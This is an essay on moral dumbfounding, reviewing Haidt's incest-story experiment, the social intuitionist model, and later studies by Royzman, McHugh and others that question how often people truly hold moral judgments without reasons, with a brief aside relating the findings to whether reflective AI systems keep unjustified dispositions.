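# Moral dumbfounding and the persistence of values people cannot justify

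## The original experiment and the question it raises

Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone holds on to a moral judgment but is puzzled to find they can give no reason for it. The term comes from social psychology and dates from about 2000, and most discussions of it start with the same short story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister of college age, are travelling through France in the summer. Alone one night in a cabin by the sea, they agree that it might be interesting to try having sex. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, but they decide not to do it again. They tell nobody, and the secret brings them closer. The question is whether it was all right for them to do this.

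In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) reported that most people immediately say the act is wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They predict emotional damage, though the story rules it out. Many finish by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but simply know that it is. Haidt wanted a theory of moral judgment that could account for people knowing that something is wrong without knowing why.

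### Five tasks and a devil's advocate

The main evidence is an experiment that Haidt ran in 2000 with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy on about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each student went through five tasks with an interviewer. The lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the manuscript at length on why the researchers chose these tasks.

One task was the Heinz dilemma, which the developmental psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had made famous. Heinz's wife is dying, a druggist has a drug that may save her, and Heinz must decide whether to break into the shop and steal it. There are many arguments on both sides. The researchers predicted that this task, unlike the other four, would prompt students to reason, and they used it as the standard of comparison.

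The story of Julie and Mark (Incest, for short) and a story called Cannibal were meant to produce the opposite effect. In Cannibal, a woman who works in a medical school's pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a human cadaver donated to the lab for research. The researchers wanted acts that students would immediately see as wrong. People in Western cultures commonly justify moral condemnation by pointing to harm, so the researchers also took care to remove the harm from both stories, leaving students who condemned the acts without that justification.

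The remaining tasks, Roach and Soul, asked students to do something rather than make a moral judgment. In Roach, the interviewer offered the student a glass of juice, dipped a sterilised cockroach into it, and offered it again. In Soul, the student could earn two dollars by signing and then ripping up a piece of paper that sold their soul, after death, to Scott Murphy. A note at the bottom said it was not a binding contract. The researchers expected people to balk at both tasks and struggle to explain why.

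In each task, the interviewer asked the student for a verdict, or asked whether the student would do the thing, and noted the answer and any argument for it. The interviewer then played devil's advocate against whatever the student had said. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) quotes the manuscript's description of the main replies to a student who condemned an act, which were that nobody came to harm and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. The manuscript does not give the exact wording, though much depends on how hard the interviewer pushed. After each task, the student filled in a questionnaire about how confused, irritated and confident he or she felt, and whether the judgment came from reasoning or from the gut.

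In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe the conversations about incest. The students argued, predictably, that it could produce a deformed child, offend other people or damage the relationship. The interviewer pointed out that the story had excluded each of these. The students tried again, recognised that each new argument failed too, and grew frustrated, fidgeting and laughing nervously.

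Two kinds of remark served as the main signs of dumbfounding. One is the unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong", given instead of a reason. The other is the admission of no reasons, in which the subject says that the act is wrong but that he or she has no reason to give. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz and significantly more about Incest. Admissions were also rarest for Heinz, and significantly more common for Incest, Cannibal and Soul. People got stuck over the worthless contract in Soul in much the same way as over incest, so the cause is probably not specific to morality.

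The admission is the stricter of the two signs, because someone who says "it's just wrong" might be refusing to discuss the matter or stating what they take to be a basic principle. But the manuscript describes the admissions as statements that the student thought an action was wrong but could not find the words to explain why, which is weaker than admitting to having no reason.

Royzman and colleagues report from the manuscript that 20% of the students initially approved of what Julie and Mark did, and 32% approved at the end. In a group of about 30, that is a net change of three or four people. Royzman and colleagues treat the remaining 68% as the study's implied rate of dumbfounding, but that figure is at best an upper limit, because it includes any student who still believed at the end that they had a good reason. Cillian McHugh (2018) notes in the doctoral thesis *"It's wrong but I can't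 explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* that the manuscript does not give the number of students the researchers classed as dumbfounded, or specify which response would have qualified.

The study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Haidt lists it as an unpublished manuscript on the *Moral Psychology* page of his website, and Lund University issued a version as a departmental report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). Nobody had directly replicated it by the time of *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), which looked for measurable signs of the effect. This is thin support for an idea that has shaped two decades of moral psychology. The experiment is decent evidence that an interviewer can leave some people dumbfounded, but very poor evidence of how common this is.

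Haidt found a similar pattern in other studies. In 1993, he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating the family dog after its death or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most subjects said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong everywhere in the world. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. When Haidt and Matthew Hersh interviewed people about sexual morality, they again saw people stutter, laugh and express surprise at finding no reasons for their judgment, and then keep it. Conservatives did this more often than liberals, though Haidt adds that the gap was widest on homosexuality and much smaller on incest.

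### What the definition includes

The manuscript defines moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". McHugh divides this definition into four elements: the subject keeps the judgment, has no supporting reasons, is stubborn, and is puzzled. He considers only the first two essential. He argues that the other two follow from them, since anyone who keeps a judgment after hearing that it has no support will look stubborn, and anyone who notices the lack of support may well feel puzzled. He allows that puzzlement can help distinguish a person who fails to find a reason from one who declines to give it.

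Some of the Virginia students were not puzzled at all. In *Jonathan Haidt*, an interview for the magazine *The Believer*, Tamler Sommers (2005) asked whether being dumbfounded bothered people, and Haidt replied that it varied. Some were visibly flustered. Others were what Murphy, who had conducted the experiment, called "comfortably dumbfounded": they said with complete poise that they didn't know, couldn't explain it, and it was just wrong. Haidt thought that most people are not particularly troubled by having no reason for a moral judgment, and that those who are tend to have a strong need to think things through. The comfortable students may not count as dumbfounded under the manuscript's wording, but they are more relevant to whether unexplained values last, because they showed no sign of regarding the missing reason as a problem.

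### Rationalism and intuitionism

The experiment challenged rationalism, the view in moral psychology that moral judgments normally rest on reasons or principles. Kohlberg was its leading figure. He gave children and adults dilemmas like Heinz's and found a progression through six levels, from concern with what happens to oneself towards an ability to see the matter from other people's positions. In his account, people could take feelings into account, but they decided by reasoning. He was explicit that he meant conscious thinking in ordinary moral language. If people do reason this way, they should be able to say what their reasons are.

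Elliot Turiel and his colleagues proposed a rationalist account of moral judgment centered on harm. In their account, people consider an act's consequences before classifying it. If it involves harm, injustice or a violation of rights, people treat it as a moral matter and the rule against it as holding everywhere. Otherwise, they treat it as a matter of social convention or personal choice. The account therefore predicts that people will not morally condemn Julie and Mark. Haidt compares the moral reasoner in the rationalist view to a judge who weighs the evidence and, in this case, would find nothing to condemn.

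Intuitionism is the opposing view that moral judgments normally arise from quick intuitions and that people find the reasons afterwards. Haidt traces it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that moral judgment resembles judgments of beauty and derives from sentiment. In philosophy, "intuitionism" usually means the stronger doctrine that there are moral truths which people can simply see. The psychological view concerns only where judgments come from and leaves open whether they are correct.

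Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning, by contrast, is conscious and takes effort. Both are ways of processing information, so he warns against treating the distinction as one between emotion and thought. They differ in speed, effort and how much of the process a person can observe.

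### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt's own theory, the social intuitionist model, has six links. Four of them are central, and a conversation shows how they fit together. Anna hears about Julie and Mark and immediately feels that what they did was wrong, which is the intuitive judgment. When her friend Ben asks her why, she looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made, which Haidt calls post hoc reasoning. She then gives Ben her arguments. Haidt supposes that if they persuade him, they do so more by triggering a new intuition in him than by their logic, and he calls this link reasoned persuasion. Ben may also come to disapprove without hearing any argument, merely because Anna disapproves and he likes her, which is called social persuasion.

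Anna in this story behaves like a lawyer defending a client, and Haidt cites research on biased reasoning to argue that she is typical. In one experiment, students with firm opinions on the death penalty read research supporting each side. They accepted the studies that supported their own views and criticized the rest.

The remaining links allow private thought to change a judgment, though Haidt expects this to be uncommon. In one, a person reasons logically to a judgment that goes against the initial intuition. He thinks this happens mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. When the intuition is strong, he expects the person to state the reasoned conclusion but still hold the intuition. In the other, reflection brings up a second, competing intuition, usually because the person imagines being in someone else's place. The person then follows the stronger intuition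 or applies a rule to choose between them. Haidt accepts that some people do change their minds alone in this way, and thinks philosophers are unusually likely to.

The model predicts that other people's arguments will occasionally shift moral judgments, mostly when the listener's first reaction was mild, and that solitary reasoning will shift them less. Haidt stresses that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cites the psychologist Jonathan Baron's work on the bad and sometimes disastrous results of following moral intuitions in public policy. He offered the model in 2001 as a plausible alternative to rationalism rather than an established fact, because much of the evidence came from research on subjects other than morality.

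### From no reason given to no reason behind the judgment

Dumbfounding matters to the case for this model because ordinary interviews cannot separate the two theories. Turiel and his colleagues found, for instance, that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief leads to the judgment. Haidt answered that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief, and the correlation would be the same. The devil's advocate provides a better test by intervening to refute the reason a person gives when asked to defend a judgment. If the judgment depended on that reason, the person should then give up the judgment.

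The judgment usually didn't change. Haidt told Sommers that people give a reason, lose it, reach for another, lose that, and finally reach deep into a pocket and find it empty. He concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". The argument is roughly that the judgment survived the loss of every stated reason, so those reasons were not supporting it. The subject tried hard to find others and expected to succeed, but couldn't, so, the argument goes, there were no others. Something else must therefore have produced the judgment, and a quick intuition is the obvious candidate.

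The claim about the stated reasons is fairly secure, at least for the length of an interview. It does not quite follow that the reasons had no part in producing the judgment, since people can keep a belief after losing their grounds for it. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment from 1980 in which subjects read case histories suggesting that risk-taking makes for better, or worse, firefighters. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless. The subjects went on believing in the link almost as before, even though their belief had come from that evidence.

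The step from "could find no others" to "there were no others" is much weaker. It works against a rationalist like Kohlberg, for whom reasons are conscious and verbal, but does little against someone who thinks people can be guided by considerations they can't put into words. McHugh notes that critics have objected that failing to articulate a reason doesn't show that there is none. Royzman and colleagues add that most of their own subjects never accepted that the siblings' night together was harmless. Astuti and Bloch have no doubt that dumbfounding is real, having often met it during fieldwork in Madagascar, where people who regard incest as a calamity could not satisfactorily say why. But they suspect that the interviewer asked about the wrong thing. They think the question about two individuals raises a bigger one about what a society would be like if brothers and sisters could do this,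 and a student who is thinking about that will have little to say about Julie and Mark in particular.

Haidt and Björklund later wrote that, in a second study, they gave half the subjects a distracting attention task during the interview. They reported that dumbfounding increased, while the subjects' judgments and openness to persuasion did not change. This would support Haidt's view, because if conscious reasoning produced the judgments, the distraction should have affected them. But the 2000 manuscript does not report this study, and McHugh, who ran a series of experiments with distracting tasks and other manipulations, found only weak evidence for explanations of this type.

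Another question is what people should do when they find they have no reasons for a judgment. The manuscript contrasts dumbfounding with a norm it attributes to rationalists, that one "should not hold a judgment in the absence of reasons". Breaking that norm may be a fault, or the norm may be wrong. Haidt faced this difficulty himself when he told Sommers that people in authority should take care of those beneath them, and Sommers asked what made this true. Haidt stalled and remarked that he felt like a subject in one of his own experiments. He then said that nothing made the claim true except that it grew out of the kind of creatures people are, but he did not withdraw it.

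These students' behaviour bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Training gives an AI system dispositions, or stable tendencies to act or judge in certain ways. Some argue that a system able to reflect, meaning to deliberately re-examine its own values, would drop any disposition it found it could not justify. People who keep condemning Julie and Mark after they can offer no more reasons seem to be a counterexample. But they are one only if they lacked reasons, rather than the words to express them, and if their judgments would survive longer thought and better arguments than an interviewer can supply in one sitting. Even then, the finding might not apply to a machine that acquired its dispositions in another way.

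## Did the subjects lack reasons, or only fail to give them?

Someone who runs out of things to say in an interview may still have a reason. She may believe the interviewer has ruled it out, or she may have offered it and seen him ignore it. The reason may also be tacit, guiding her even though she can't put it into words.

Royzman and colleagues use an example to show what lacking a reason would involve. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her colleague Bernie offers her a can without the dolphin-free label and explains that he has looked into the brand, which uses a tuna species that dolphins don't swim with. Cassie understands this and still refuses the can. She is being unreasonable only if dolphins are her sole concern and she believes what Bernie has told her. If she doubts his research, or has a private rule against taking gifts from colleagues, she has a reason, even if she doesn't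 tell Bernie what it is.

A student who condemns Julie and Mark lacks a reason only if she believes that nobody came to harm and that a harmless act can't be wrong. The Virginia researchers assumed that their subjects believed both. Royzman and colleagues checked these assumptions in three studies, all with undergraduates in psychology classes.

### Whether readers believe the story

Haidt's team wrote a story in which nothing bad happens, but readers don't have to believe it. People find it hard to accept facts in a story that clash with what they know. Royzman and colleagues cite reading experiments in which subjects had trouble with cats that eat carrots, even after the story had established that its cats were vegetarians. The idea that a brother and sister could sleep together and simply grow closer may be just as hard to accept. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson made this criticism in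 *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012). He called the contraception a red herring, because the real danger is that Julie and Mark will irreparably damage their relationship as siblings.

In Study 1, 24 students read the story and rated how believable several claims about it were, from 0 to 100. Nobody interviewed them or asked for a moral verdict. On average, they gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, 37 to the claim that they would never have sex with each other again, 25 to the claim that the sex would not harm their relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or people close to them. Every student rated at least one of these four claims at 40 or below, and 16 of the 24 rated one at 10 or below.

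These averages are low enough that the small sample is not much of a worry. The lack of a comparison story is a bigger problem. "No bad consequences" for anyone is a strong claim about any sexual encounter, and some readers might doubt it even in a story about two strangers on holiday. But the study does show that these readers had not accepted that the act was harmless, which the Virginia interviewer treated as settled.

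### How an interview can make people withdraw their reasons

Haidt could answer that the devil's advocate was there to remove such doubts. If students stopped mentioning harm after hearing the counterarguments, perhaps the counterarguments had convinced them. Study 2 tested this with 28 students, using an interview modelled on the original.

The students who disapproved received a list of five reasons, and could choose as many as they liked or add their own. Two of the reasons were that the act *will* harm the siblings or people close to them, two were that it *could have* harmed them, and one was inbreeding. A sixth option, for students who found no good reason, began "I don't have a strong reason at this point" and added that the act still felt wrong. The interviewer then recited a speech about consent, contraception, privacy and the absence of regrets, and ended by declaring it a given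 that no harm had occurred or would occur. He asked again for the verdict, then for the reasons. He did not ask what the students actually believed until the end.

Of the 28 students, 21 disapproved. Two of these chose the sixth option at the outset, so only 19 heard the speech, and none of the 19 changed their verdict. But the average number of reasons students picked from the list fell from about two before the speech to 0.3 afterwards. Thirteen more students now chose the sixth option, making 15 who had declared themselves dumbfounded. Some frowned and said they were confused, much as Haidt's subjects had.

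The speech had changed the subjects' answers but not their beliefs. When they were then asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed.

The students even gave up reasons that the speech had not rebutted. If an act is wrong because it could have hurt someone, learning that it hurt no one does not make it acceptable. Seventeen students had offered a reason of this kind or appealed to a moral rule. Fifteen of them withdrew at least one such reason, and 13 of them declared themselves dumbfounded.

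When the interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to the 17 students who showed it, all of them agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. About a third couldn't explain why they had done so. Most of the others said that they had felt pressure, or had understood that they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred. People normally behave this way in conversation. When the interviewer keeps insisting that nobody was hurt, a cooperative student stops bringing up harm, and one who persists risks looking slow or rude. Saying "I don't know" also gets the interview over with. Royzman and colleagues compare the result to a false confession in a police interrogation.

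Embarrassment might have had a similar effect on answers about Cannibal. In an earlier study by the psychologist Jesse Bering, undergraduates answered questions about a man who had just died in a car crash. Even some who believed that the self ends at death said that he knew he was dead. A student who vaguely felt that the woman in the pathology lab had mistreated the dead person might not want to say so to a researcher.

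Study 2 is good evidence that an interview can make people with reasons look dumbfounded. It can't show how often this happened in Virginia, since the original wording is lost. Royzman's speech was also blunt, and his sixth option was easy to choose, because a student with a weak reason could honestly say that she had no strong one. The final conversation has a weakness too, because an interviewer who can pressure students into disowning their reasons can presumably also pressure them into reclaiming them. The answers about belief are more trustworthy, because the students gave them just after a speech telling them to believe the opposite.

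### "It's just wrong" as a rule

Haidt's team counted "it's just wrong" as an unsupported declaration, but it can also be a short way of stating a rule. In Study 2, ten students added reasons of their own, and six of these reasons began as bare declarations such as "It's immoral". When the interviewer asked for more, the students expanded all six into arguments from a rule, for example that incest is inherently immoral, this was incest, and therefore it was immoral.

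Study 3, which surveyed 53 students over a semester, found the same link without an interviewer. When asked in writing to explain their verdicts, 20 gave answers such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong". Four weeks later, these students were more likely than the rest to agree that breaking an established moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if it harms nobody.

According to Royzman and colleagues, Jacobson argued that people can condemn Julie and Mark within almost every tradition in Western ethics without pointing to actual harm. They can appeal to duties, to good character, or to the rules that would do most good if everyone followed them. The interviewer, playing devil's advocate, accepted none of these reasons and told students that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. This is awkward given Haidt's later moral foundations theory, which includes purity as a moral concern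 in its own right. The theory's questionnaire includes an item on whether people should avoid disgusting acts even when nobody is harmed. A student who believed people should avoid such acts therefore had a reason for condemning Julie and Mark that Haidt would later recognize.

Subjects can also cite harm as the reason for having a rule. When Royzman and colleagues asked the students who thought norm-breaking inherently wrong why they thought so, about 71% of the answers appealed to bad consequences in general. So a student who mentions deformed children may be explaining why there is a taboo on incest, rather than predicting what will happen to Julie. Pointing out that the siblings used contraception doesn't refute that explanation, just as an empty road doesn't refute the view that drivers should always stop at red lights.

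If this defence of the students counts any general rule as a reason, though, hardly anybody could ever lack one, because anyone who condemns an act can say that acts of that kind are wrong. Haidt is entitled to ask what supports the rule. Some students could answer him. Those who could only repeat that incest is wrong don't fit the manuscript's definition of dumbfounding very well, but they still hold a value they can't explain, because they base their verdict on a rule they can't justify.

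### Finding people who really had no reasons

Study 3 was designed to identify students who had neither kind of reason. In the first survey, the 53 students read the story, and 68% said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Four weeks later, the students answered a second survey about whether breaking a norm for fun is wrong only when someone is harmed or wrong regardless, and whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed and that there would be no bad consequences. The delay made students less likely to shape these answers to fit their earlier verdict.

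Fourteen students believed both that nobody came to harm and that harmless norm-breaking isn't wrong. Ten of them had said the act was OK, as a rationalist would expect. The researchers interviewed the other four, who had condemned it. They showed each student a summary of their answers, invited changes, and pointed out the inconsistency if the student made none.

One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he did not disapprove himself. This left three students who had truly condemned the act without a reason. One woman dropped her judgment. Another student kept the judgment but dropped the principle that harmless acts are not wrong. The third, a man, admitted that his answers were inconsistent but changed none of them. Royzman and colleagues count him as the study's only case of moral dumbfounding.

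Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding among students who read the story at 1 in 53, or 1.9%. The 53 include 17 students who never condemned the act and so had no judgment to defend. The researchers add that the rate is not significantly greater than zero, but this test is irrelevant to whether dumbfounding exists, because one real case is enough to show that it does.

Among the students who lacked both kinds of reason, the rate was 1 in 14, or 7%. This comparison favours rationalism most, because 11 of the 14 did not condemn the act.

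Of the three people who condemned the act without a reason, one persisted. This figure comes closest to showing whether people give up values they can't support, but it is almost worthless as an estimate because, with three people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. It also obscures that two of the three still condemned the act at the end. The woman who gave up her principle was no longer dumbfounded, because she now thought that harmless acts could be wrong. But she had changed her general view to protect a particular verdict, which fits Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client.

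The philosopher Stephen Butterfill objects to Royzman and colleagues' approach in his lecture notes *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?* The Virginia experiment treated dumbfounding as a matter of degree and compared it across tasks. Royzman and colleagues used only the incest story and replaced the comparison with a strict set of criteria. Butterfill sees no reason to abandon the original approach just because few people meet the new criteria. He is right that the three studies do not undermine the difference between Heinz and Incest. But conversational pressure could help produce that difference. When a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer could answer each reason with a line from the story that seemed to refute it. The Heinz story has no such lines, so the reasons students gave about it were harder to refute.

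### Harm that could have happened

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that a reader can accept that no harm was done and still blame Julie and Mark for the risk, because they didn't know in advance that everything would turn out well. People likewise condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because he could have killed someone.

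They tested the idea online. They made Julie and Mark first cousins because almost everyone condemns sex between siblings, so the wrongness ratings would have bunched at the top of the scale. In the first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong the act was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for a version of Cannibal. Two further experiments added four new stories about incest and bestiality and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.63.

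People in these experiments also reported how disgusted they felt, and in five of the six stories disgust correlated more strongly with their verdicts than risk did. For the cousins, the correlation was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. This seems to conflict with Royzman's Study 3, in which disgust stopped predicting condemnation once the analysis included disbelief about the siblings' relationship. The results may differ because Royzman and colleagues asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, while Stanley and colleagues asked people how "disgusted" they were, a word that people also use for moral disapproval. A correlation also doesn't show that disgust caused the verdicts. A review by Guglielmo (2015), *Moral judgment as information processing*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies that tried to make moral judgments harsher by inducing disgust. The effect was small,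 about a tenth of a standard deviation, and vanished after a correction for unpublished results.

In an experiment with 636 people, Stanley and colleagues tested whether thinking about risk affects the verdict. Half read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read about three irrelevant ways things could have gone differently, such as the cousins visiting Switzerland instead. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, participants rated the cousins' act 5.04 after reading about possible harms and 4.57 otherwise. They rated the woman's eating of human flesh 6.46 and 6.11, respectively.

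So people do respond to this reason, but only slightly. Those who read about Switzerland still put the cousins above the middle of the scale. Either they had thought of the risks without prompting, or something else was producing most of the condemnation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no devil's advocate, so we don't know whether people who get stuck in an interview have risk in mind. Stanley and colleagues also note that driving sober to the shops puts others at risk and nobody condemns it. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark for the risk therefore still has to explain why this risk was unacceptable, and an interviewer could presumably get many people stuck on that question too.

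### Judging the person instead of the act

The interviewer asked whether it was OK for Julie and Mark to make love, a question about the act, but people may be reacting partly to the character of the people in such stories. In earlier studies by Royzman and others, subjects had called the siblings impulsive and irresponsible. Showing that nobody was hurt does little to rebut that criticism.

Uhlmann and Zhu, in *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, separated judgments of acts from judgments of character by comparing two men. One, from a story in Haidt's earlier research, has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks and eats it. The other steals a chicken from a supermarket. People rated the theft as the worse act, but thought the man who had sex with the chicken had the worse character. Two more studies compared eating a dead dog with stealing meat, and again people judged the person who ate the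 dog more harshly than the act of eating it.

Uhlmann and Zhu then asked 100 people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that they couldn't explain their judgment. When the judgment was about the act, people felt less able to explain it for sex with the chicken (an average of 3.44) than for the theft (1.93), which is the usual dumbfounding pattern. When the judgment was about character, the pattern reversed, with averages of 2.48 for the man who had sex with the chicken and 3.52 for the thief. A thief may be poor or desperate, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for what the other man did. The more people felt that his behaviour revealed his character, the less trouble they reported explaining why they thought badly of him.

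Haidt's students might therefore have had more to say if the interviewer had asked what they thought of Julie and Mark, but nobody has run that interview. Uhlmann and Zhu asked people whether they could explain their judgments but didn't have them try. They also say that their results don't undercut the original finding, since people still had more difficulty with the harmless act than with the harmful one. The difficulty was mild, though, as the average rating of 3.44 means that people leaned towards disagreeing that they couldn't explain their judgment.

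Guglielmo's review also questions how far these findings generalize. Most of the stories in this research provoke disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger, because anger depends more on what someone intended. So dumbfounding may be much rarer when people judge theft, cruelty or lying. Guglielmo's later paper, *Unfounded dumbfounding* (2018), argues that people's concerns about harm and purity undermine the evidence for dumbfounding.

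### Whether the harm or the wrongness comes first

The social psychologist Kurt Gray has developed the most general version of the claim that people see harm where researchers see none. In his theory, people judge an act immoral when they perceive an agent intentionally harming someone vulnerable. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews in India, in which Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. An American may see no harm in the meal, but the Brahmins believed it could keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Gray and colleagues think psychologists should take such perceptions seriously instead of overriding them with their own. They report that ratings of acts' impurity and harmfulness correlate at above 0.86, so high that the two hardly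 seem distinct.

A correlation that high could also mean that people use both scales to say how bad they think an act is. *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?* (Ditto, Liu and Wojcik, 2012) objects that the theory seems to make moral offence impossible unless someone perceives suffering.

Intuitionists have a stronger reply. They accept that people perceive harm but deny that perceiving it explains the judgment. On this view, a student feels at once that Julie and Mark did wrong and infers that they must have damaged their relationship, so the belief in harm is one more reason found afterwards. Gray's own work lends this some support. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) describes a loop in which perceiving harm makes an act seem immoral, and seeing an act as immoral makes people perceive harm.

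Royzman and colleagues concede that many students in Study 2 may have reasoned this way, but answer that the students sincerely believed in the harm, wherever the belief came from. In Study 3, students with a strong desire to be consistent, or to make a good impression, were no more likely than others to say that harm would follow. If the belief was sincere, the students had a reason, and it was wrong to classify them as having none.

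This answer works as a defence of the students. "Wrong because harmful, and harmful because wrong" is a poor argument, but a person who holds both beliefs still has a reason to give. The answer does not show that reasons produced the judgment, which was the larger claim that Haidt wanted to refute. If the students inferred the harm from the wrongness, intuition came first, as Haidt says, but most of them were not dumbfounded, and his theory loses its best-known demonstration.

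There is little evidence on whether the judgment of wrongness or the expectation of harm came first. In Study 2, five of the seven students who did not condemn the siblings still couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences. They couldn't have inferred the harm from a judgment that the act was wrong, so some people expect harm simply because of what they know about families. These five students also show that expecting harm isn't enough to make someone condemn the act. Students who disapproved and those who didn't differed more sharply on whether the siblings' relationship would be damaged (19 of 21 expected damage, against one of seven), but either theory would predict that.

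Whether the expectation of harm comes before or after the judgment also matters for the 1.9% figure. Study 3 excluded everyone who expected harm, because they were considered to have a reason. If a strong intuition creates that expectation, the study excluded the people most likely to keep their judgment after losing their reasons, and the rate is too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, similarly object that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a judgment is based on it. To test this, researchers would need to change people's belief in the harm and see whether their judgment changed, and then change the judgment and see whether the belief changed. Stanley and colleagues tried only the first, and the judgment moved by less than half a point.

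## How often dumbfounding appears under stricter tests

Estimates of dumbfounding over Julie and Mark range from the 68% that Royzman and colleagues inferred for the Virginia study to the 1.9% they found in their own. Much of the gap comes from who is counted as dumbfounded. The 68% includes everyone who still condemned the act, while the 1.9% excludes everyone who endorsed a reason. Researchers could also count only people who made unsupported declarations, or only those who admitted they had no reasons.

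Most of the evidence on how these choices affect the rate comes from a single group led by McHugh in Limerick, Ireland.

### Repeating the Virginia interview

The first study in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* repeated the interview with 31 students and graduates of two colleges in Limerick. McHugh explains in his thesis that he changed the Heinz story because the Virginia students had condemned Julie and Mark but mostly sided with Heinz, so comparing the two stories also meant comparing people defending a condemnation with people defending an approval. He added a line in which the druggist has Heinz arrested, and discussed the druggist's behaviour instead of Heinz's. Of the 31 participants, 27 called the druggist's behaviour wrong. McHugh also dropped Roach and Soul and added Trolley, in which Paul pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

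McHugh also had to revise Cannibal, the scenario in which a woman in a lab eats flesh from a donated body. In the original Virginia version, people had donated their bodies for research, and students in the pilot interviews argued that eating a body isn't research. That is a good reason to condemn the woman, so in McHugh's version people donated their bodies for the general use of the lab's researchers.

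The interviewer challenged each judgment until the student had no more arguments. McHugh counted "it's just wrong" as dumbfounding only if the student was then asked for a reason and failed to give one. By this standard, students admitted having no reasons in 17% of cases and made unsupported declarations in 9%. McHugh coded the videos himself, though he used a written codebook. Dumbfounded students were silent for longer, expressed more doubt and tried more often to find a reason than the others, so they seem to have been searching for an answer rather than refusing to give one.

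### The critical slide

Interviews are slow, and the interviewer's manner can affect the answers, so the group moved the task to a computer. Participants read a story, judged it, and worked through a set of counterarguments. They then saw what the researchers call the critical slide, which contained a defence of the behaviour, a question about how it could be wrong, and three possible answers.

In the first version, one of the answers was an unsupported declaration, "It's just wrong", and many people chose it for every story. This is not very informative, because someone with a good reason might also choose it as the most emphatic answer available. The researchers therefore replaced it with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The other choices were "There is nothing wrong" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". Anyone who claimed to have a valid reason had to type it.

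With this version, 20% of a college sample (Study 3a) gave the dumbfounded answer, as did 16% of a sample recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks (Study 3b). When the researchers also counted people who typed an unsupported declaration, the rates rose by half or more, to 32% and 24%. The lower figures are safer, since Royzman's students had been able to expand such declarations into arguments from a rule.

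Even the lower figures may be too high. "I can't think of a reason" describes what comes to mind at that moment, and a person who has a reason but doubts it may choose this answer as the closest fit. McHugh's group replies that people are reluctant to admit they have no reason, and that someone who accepts that her reasons have failed but keeps her judgment is dumbfounded by definition. The second point is fair if she thinks the counterarguments have defeated her reasons, but not if she has merely lost confidence in them. The slide also states that Julie and Mark harmed nobody. Although nobody watches participants answer, they may still take this statement as an instruction to disregard harm.

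### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object to excluding everyone who endorses a reason. They imagine two friends, John and Pat. John suggests a swim, but Pat says getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be packed, and Pat agrees. Pat has endorsed the crowds as a reason for not going, but he had decided before he heard about them. A participant who agrees that the siblings' relationship will suffer may be doing the same thing.

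The example shows that people can endorse a reason that played no part in their decision. But Pat has two reasons and could state either, so the example isn't evidence that people are dumbfounded.

The group makes a better point about the interviews that reduced Royzman's dumbfounded students from four to one. Four out of 53 is significantly more than zero, and the number fell only after the interviewers had pointed out contradictions and invited changes. Royzman and colleagues blamed social pressure for dumbfounding, but their interviewers applied pressure that could make it disappear. This criticism applies to the two students who changed their answers, but not to the third, a man who had never disapproved of the siblings.

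McHugh and colleagues then ran three surveys on the incest story, using the critical slide and Royzman's questions about harm and norms. They also asked participants to type the reason for their verdict right after reading the story, before any counterarguments. Under their revised criteria, they excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and typed it unprompted. As a concession to Royzman, they accepted "it's just wrong" as stating a rule. In the second and third surveys, to be excluded, people who cited harm also had to apply the same principle to other activities.

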